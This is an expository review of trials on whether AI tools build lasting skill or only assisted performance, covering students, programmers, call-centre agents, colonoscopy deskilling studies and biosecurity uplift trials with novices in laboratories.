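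Students outside trials seem to use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam results. The drop in exam results was concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the analysis of a commercial mathematics platform, offers similar evidence. After ChatGPT's release, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly on supervised tests fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. FutureEd describes this as a fall from about 80 percent correct to about 60, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 percent. A 25 percent drop in the odds would take students from 80 percent correct to 75.

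Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown whether AI tools can produce long-term gains. There is just as little evidence of long-term losses. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use could build up over months or years, but their longest experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and they did not retest anyone later. The 6-point loss on fractions might grow with repeated use or disappear after one evening of ordinary practice.

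### A tutor for a whole semester

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, tested an AI tutor in ordinary university courses. In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add a GPT-4o tutor that drew on materials the instructors selected. The trial included 2,379 students in subjects from English to biology.

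In courses that allowed a comparison between sections, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all the courses the difference was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university as for other students.

Students with the tutor also participated much less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of the drop in their other online activity may be harmless, because a student can ask the tutor when an essay is due instead of looking it up. That doesn't explain the drop in quizzes, since asking the tutor about a quiz is no substitute for taking it.

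The Maryland trial measures how adding this tutor affected students' results. It is weaker evidence about what they could do alone, because a course grade is not an unassisted test. If an instructor gives marks for taking part, a student who skips the discussions will get a lower grade without necessarily knowing less. Students in both groups could presumably also use ChatGPT at home. With only 15 instructors in each group, ordinary differences in teaching and marking also make the estimate imprecise.

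One reason the tutor didn't help may be what students asked it for. About 74 percent of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

Jing Liu, who led the trial, also studied an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Teachers chose which pupils got the problems, so those who solved more may have been keener and might have scored higher without Goblins. Only the Maryland study was a randomised trial, so the contrast between the two studies is weaker than it looks.

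### Hints or answers

In a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026), 199 US college students got feedback from GPT-5 on a set of tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints first and the answer later. The students who got immediate answers did better on the test afterwards, whereas Bastani and colleagues' result had suggested that AI tutors should give hints and withhold answers. The students who got hints first said they felt more encouraged and more independent.

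These results may be compatible, because learning could depend on whether a student tries the problem before seeing the answer. In the Turkish trial, students could ask the chatbot for a solution before attempting anything. In Cao and colleagues' study, students got the answer as feedback on work they had submitted. A student who has just made a mistake can compare her reasoning with the correct version, which she can't do if she starts with the answer. The people who practised fractions on their own also saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong.

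Direct evidence that students learn more by trying a task before consulting AI is weak so far. Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students write hints for fixing faulty code. Some could consult GPT-4 at any time, some only after submitting their own hint, and some not at all. Making students try first led to better hints during practice, but the three groups did not differ reliably on the test afterwards. With about 32 people in each group, the trial had 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

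### Help on demand or rationed help

Delaying access to an AI tutor is another way to make students think for themselves first. In the Berlin trial, a third group read the textbook without the tutor for 10 minutes, then had the tutor for the remaining 15. These students scored only 0.13 standard deviations above the group with no tutor, which could be chance, and 0.21 below the group that had the tutor all along (*p* = 0.066). Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the delayed group would do best. Once these students got access, they sent a burst of long prompts, while those who had the tutor from the start worked it gradually into their reading.

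In a 12-week chess-training study by Poulidis and colleagues (2025), players who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked improved less than players who received tips only at key moments that the system chose. This fits the guidance hypothesis from research on movement.

Rotter and colleagues (2026) studied 105 students in Spain who read texts with a chatbot that was always available, a chatbot that software switched on only at selected moments, or no chatbot. Students with limited access scored higher afterwards than those with unlimited access, but not reliably higher than those without a chatbot. Limiting access may have prevented some harm without making the chatbot useful.

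These trials rationed help in very different ways. A fixed 10-minute wait delays a student's question about the first page, whereas a tip at a critical moment in a chess game comes when the player needs it. The Berlin result is a reason not to impose arbitrary delays, but it doesn't show that students can judge when they need help.

### What best explains the disagreement?

These are the main trials with a test after practice, with effects in standard deviations where they are available:

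| Trial | What the AI did during practice | When the test came | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, chatbot | Solved maths problems on request | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani, tutor | Gave hints on maths problems | Same session | About 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved fraction problems on request | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Oreopoulos | Gave hints on maths problems | Later | About 0 |
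| Fischer and colleagues, full access | Answered questions about a textbook | Immediately | 0.34 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explained a topic or drafted an essay | One week later | 0.27 |
| Barcaui | Helped to prepare a presentation | 45 days later | Negative |

Whether a tool gives hints or answers separates the gains from the losses better than the timing of the test does. Gains and losses both appear on immediate and delayed tests, while the two clear losses on mathematics problems came from tools that would solve the problems for students. But hints did not produce a gain in either mathematics trial in the table, and Cao and colleagues' students learned more from answers.

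A better explanation is that students do worse when the AI does the kind of work they will later be tested on. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 did the calculations, and the test consisted of calculations. At Middlebury, the AI took over some of the writing, but the test covered facts and concepts. Students in the AI group spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching, so the AI freed time for what the test measured. Barcaui's students also saved time, but they spent it on other things.

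Walker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a larger set of trials. They see more promise in AI that explains unfamiliar topics than in AI that does students' assignments for them, although neither helps consistently. Like Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements, this explanation is easier to apply after the results are known than before. The trials also differ in age group, subject, model and payment, and any of these differences could explain part of the pattern.

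At Middlebury, however, Contractor and Reyes found no such loss among students who, according to chat logs, had mostly got the AI to do the work for them. With AI, these students wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were almost exactly as good as the comparison group's, though they should have been worse if handing over the writing had deprived them of useful practice. But only about 23 students had relied on AI this way, and missing half an hour of practice is unlikely to change how well an undergraduate writes.

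## Do workers gain skill from AI, or only output?

Most workplace trials can't show whether workers gain skill from AI because they never test them after taking it away. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with customer-service agents on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. Agents given an AI assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings from customers. The weakest agents' ratings rose most, but this could have happened either because they learned to handle customers better or because they sent the AI's suggestions without learning anything. The best agents' ratings fell, but that isn't evidence of lost skill, because they still had the AI and may have accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. The paper leaves learning and deskilling to future research.

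Trials with programmers usually don't test for lasting skill either. Peng and colleagues found that programmers wrote a simple web server about 56 percent faster with GitHub's Copilot, but they didn't measure how well the programmers could code without it a week later. Lasting skill may not matter to an employer who will always have the tool. It matters more if workers have to check the AI's work, because spotting a mistake can take the same knowledge as doing the job.

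### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested what workers could do after ChatGPT was taken away. They recruited consultants at BCG, a management consultancy. Most said they had no coding experience. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. One group had ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The comparison group had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. The tasks were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone, so the consultants had to contribute. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT.

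The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the comparison group on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 on prediction. On the coding and statistics tasks, consultants who had ChatGPT and already knew some coding matched professional data scientists working without AI. But Wiles and colleagues found no evidence from the technical questions that the ChatGPT group knew more than the comparison group. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

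The comparison group had practised too, so both groups may have learned something, and about equally. Three hours is also a short time to learn data science. The trial is therefore weak evidence that consultants learn nothing from ChatGPT, though it is good evidence that people can perform much better with AI and keep little or none of that gain without it.

The number of participants is also a concern. The abstract gives 573, but the introduction describes a trial of 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. If ChatGPT made people more likely to submit work, those who did so in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

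The ChatGPT group also became more overconfident about the tool and was worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems it could solve, so practice did not improve even this skill. Background knowledge may matter more than practice. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people using AI for work outside their expertise. They all brainstormed equally well, but people whose skills were far from the subject did 13 percent worse than experts at carrying out the work.

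### What happens when the assistant goes down

The main evidence that workers keep some skill from using AI is a call-centre study in which they stayed faster during AI outages. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a large software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with AI resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more.

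Agents with AI and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. They may have learned the job faster, or the AI may have done for them what experience does for others. Outages help to separate these explanations because the suggestions disappear while the agents keep working. Suppose these are the numbers of problems that agents resolve per hour:

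| | Before the AI arrives | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with AI, on a normal day | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| The same agents, during an outage | – | 2.4 |
| Agents still waiting for the AI | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The removal drop is 0.2. During the outage, the agents who normally have AI resolve 0.4 more problems per hour than they used to. The agents still waiting for AI have improved by 0.2 just from doing the job, so the retained gain is the remaining 0.2.

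Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents were more productive during AI outages than before they had AI. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the AI more, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. We would expect this if agents were learning from the suggestions. But agents who have had AI for longer also have more experience of the job, and those who follow suggestions closely may be keener to improve.

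Outages of the AI assistant may not happen at random. If it tends to fail at busy times, support agents may be handling more chats at once. If it fails along with the company's other software, many customers may be asking the same easy question. Either could change the number of problems agents resolve per hour without any change in their skill. An agent may also get through a short outage by reusing replies the AI suggested that morning, which she might not remember a month later.

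Some lasting learning is still plausible for the agents. They saw suggested replies to real customers day after day and had to decide whether each one was good enough to send, whereas the consultants had only two tasks.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning on the job more directly. They gave 52 professional or freelance programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

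Shen and Tamkin needed several attempts to keep the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35 percent of that group used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 percent, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the comparison group on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percent of the available points, although the paper gives 17 percent. The AI group averaged roughly 51 percent, calculated from results for 24 of its 26 members, which puts the comparison group at about 66 percent. The effect size was 0.74, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the loss could be small or very large.

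The AI group was not reliably faster (*p* = 0.39), but the trial may understate how much time AI saves. Four people in the comparison group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Stopping the clock at 35 minutes makes those four look faster than they were. In the last pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for the main trial, which made it a better test of learning Trio but removed one of the AI's practical advantages.

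They also sorted people in the AI group by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
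| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the comparison group, and the other 12 averaged 33 percent. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more already, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the harm. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people.

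The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI had to fix three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. This fits the student trials, where people tended to do worse if the AI had done the kind of work that the test later covered.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it measured what they picked up while working, not what they would remember a month later or how quickly they would catch up if they kept using Trio. They were also paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible, so those with AI had little reason to study code that already worked. Some said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs might have made more effort, although deadlines at work can create much the same pressure to finish quickly.

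### Feeling faster and being slower

Output can be hard to measure, and workers' impressions of it can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial with software developers. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

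The result was the percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Developers predicted that AI would shorten their task times by 24 percent, while outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent. Measured task times were 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had shortened their task times by 20 percent.

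The developers' overall impression contradicted the task times they had reported themselves. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not claim that AI slows programmers in general. These developers knew their code unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The tools were also much weaker than today's.

The trial can't show whether the developers' skills changed, because each developer switched between working with and without AI. As in a crossover trial, the effects of one condition could carry over into the other.

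### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. For the original developers, the estimated change in completion time with AI was now −18 percent, with an interval from −38 to +9. For the new ones it was −4 percent, with an interval from −15 to +9. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger.

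Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. Suppose AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the rest. Her true saving is 2 hours out of 10, or 20 percent. If she keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is half an hour out of 7 hours, or about 7 percent.

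A participant in the first trial had already held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The original slowdown may therefore have been exaggerated too.

Other problems arose after the tasks had been assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI will look too short. Developers who let an AI agent work on one task while they did another found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

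*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives a sense of how much the missing tasks and people might matter. The overall speed-up in METR's data was about 6 percent, but it rises to 20 percent under deliberately generous assumptions about who and what was missing. The 20 percent figure is a calculation of what selection could have hidden, not a measured speed-up.

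METR has since turned partly to questionnaires, and in a survey published in May it asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work (METR, 2026). The workers estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the period of the trial that found a slowdown, though that trial measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in that trial had been.

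METR is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back only certain tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. It would also come closer to measuring skill if everyone did some tasks without AI at the end.

### Failing to learn and losing a skill

The programmers who learned Trio had no skill with it to lose. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that someone already had, and detecting it takes different evidence. Suppose a hospital tests new and experienced nurses on dosage problems without AI, with these invented average scores:

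| | At the start | After a year with AI | After a year without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nurses | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Experienced nurses | 90 | 80 | 88 |

The retained gain is negative for both groups, at −15 points for the new nurses and −8 for the experienced nurses. The new nurses improved by 15 points during their year with AI, but would have improved by 30 without it. The experienced nurses got 10 points worse, and would have got 2 points worse without AI.

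To detect a failure to learn, the hospital needs a comparison group of new nurses who learn without AI over the same period. If it only tested the nurses with AI at the start and end of that period, it would see an improvement and miss that they had learned less than they would have without AI. To detect deskilling, it needs scores from before the experienced nurses had AI, to show that they had the skill. It also needs a group of experienced nurses who keep working without AI, to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

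### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. It had no comparison group that continued without AI.

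Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some support, finding that people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. But doctors who look less carefully may still have the skill to do so. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI on other days, and might have returned to their old habits after a few weeks without it.

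### What else changed that winter

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of people aged 60 or over but only 15 percent of younger people. The later group also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 left the result almost unchanged, but this can't correct for differences the researchers didn't record. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

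The results with AI also suggest that something else had changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they found before they had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors had only become careless on days without AI, their rate on days with it should have been above 28.4 percent. They may have become less careful on both kinds of day, but fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain both low rates.

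Budzyń and colleagues argue that looking only at the later period may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Detection in that period was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it. If the 22.4 percent is low because the doctors had come to rely on AI, part of the gain only offsets that decline. The same effect might explain some of the success of AI in other colonoscopy trials.

Fatigue from a heavier workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra capacity came from the suspended screening programme, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. The study lacked data on how long each examination took, which would have helped show whether doctors were rushing.

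The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be chance. Rates fell further at centres where they started higher. Regression to the mean could explain why the best performers fell most, but it would explain the overall decline only if the first three months had been unusually good.

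If the doctors did miss more growths, the missed growths were probably the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient was nearly the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it.

### The researchers' replies and later studies

When the study came out, its researchers told The Hospitalist that the decrease "points to a genuine change in behavior". Four months later, in their reply to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating and said clinical studies still had to determine whether the effect was genuine. The later description is fairer, because the study was a before-and-after comparison and many other things changed between the two periods.

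In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting attention to other parts of the job, such as examining the whole bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish study offers no direct evidence that the doctors improved at anything else, but separate records would at least show whether unassisted detection was getting worse.

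Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. These are the percentages of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

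| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their results before and after they used it were about the same, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors also showed no reliable change. Their odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with about 0.70 in Poland, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely among them.

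But the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was no longer available, when any habit of relying on it might already have faded. They also counted only growths of 5 millimetres or more, so they would have missed a decline in detecting smaller ones. And they had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so added experience could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors, whose last test came about 17 months after their first.

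*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study was not randomised, and the doctors could have improved for many other reasons over three years.

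A critical comment, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to another of the Japanese results, that doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The comment suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction would need to have a remarkably large effect to explain the difference, and since patients were not randomly assigned, the rooms may simply have received different patients. But the comment raises a fair question about using adenoma detection to measure skill, because a doctor can raise her rate by finding more tiny growths without getting better at finding dangerous ones.

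The evidence for deskilling therefore comes mainly from one before-and-after study, and the two later studies do not support a lasting loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the findings inconsistent. Evidence is even scarcer outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence about doctors' skills after exposure to AI, the Polish study.

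## What do trials of dangerous capabilities measure?

Governments and AI companies also run uplift trials to find out whether AI would help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon. These trials normally measure assisted gain. Participants have the AI throughout, and researchers compare them with people who have only the internet.

Trial results help a company decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated the model as having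 reached only the lower threshold and gave the public a version with extra safeguards.

Companies used to rely more on benchmarks, which test the AI alone. As long as models scored below experts, a company could argue that they added little risk. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, so benchmarks could no longer rule out the risk. A high score still doesn't prove that a model would enable a beginner to cause harm, because the beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the physical work.

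### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of that physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They all received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

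For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The materials were harmless, and nobody gave the participants technical instruction. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

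| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but so few people finished that one or two more in that group would have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the actual completion rate, the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

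The trial is more informative about the difference between completion rates than about their ratio. By a standard method for comparing two proportions, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which is good evidence against the 22-point gain the trial was designed to detect. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The ratio matters to someone worried about many amateurs who each have a small chance of success.

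On the cell-growing task, the AI group's 13.5-point advantage was close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059), but the test counted only differences in AI's favour. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.1. People with AI also finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

### A pooled estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent.

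The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from tasks that more people completed, where the AI group usually did better. That is reasonable if AI helps in similar ways across tasks, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

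People with AI got further even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Still, getting started sooner could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The people without AI were guessing about a tool they couldn't use, so their growing confidence in it is poor evidence of how much it would have helped.

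### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. These are their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
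|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. They may have misjudged novices' ability more than the effect of AI.

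Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In the first survey, forecasters had also estimated the risk if a later trial found that 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate rose only to 0.7 percent, presumably because an attack requires much more than laboratory skill.

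The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with newer models was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

If the AI group failed because the AI gave bad advice, those forecasts may be too low, since AI advice has improved. Some readers of the trial had taken it as proof that biology depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people get from doing the work and can't easily put into words. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, challenges this reading. It analyses the participants' conversations with the AI and reports that the 2025 models frequently gave wrong advice.

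The DNA task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got past the main planning step, and 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded in the laboratory, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But that analysis counted people as correct if their requested materials included the right ones, even if they then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that at most 29 people had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

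If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the AI's planning mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis also can't show that AI made planning worse, since Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

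Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, but better advice wouldn't necessarily produce many more finished projects, because more than half the people with a workable plan still failed.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals more broadly against relying too much on attackers' inexperience. It draws on the SecureBio scientists' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial gives this warning some support, because more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher. However, the low completion rate for the three tasks together suggests that inexperience is still an obstacle.

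### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave five of them ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. The task was a common, harmless procedure that took about three days. Three of the five people with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

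After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the comparison group's total as three, but its description of the second attempts implies two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the groups' results.

Romero-Severson and colleagues say that "real uplift" occurs when AI raises a beginner's practical skills enough to perform a complex task competently. They measured success with the AI still available, although their description suggests a skill the person would keep.

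They also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical power, because people vary so much and large trials are hard to run. Observation can reveal where an AI goes wrong, as when it told people in early sessions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and watching five people succeed with an AI doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

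### Biology on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Estimated accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, and people with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets.

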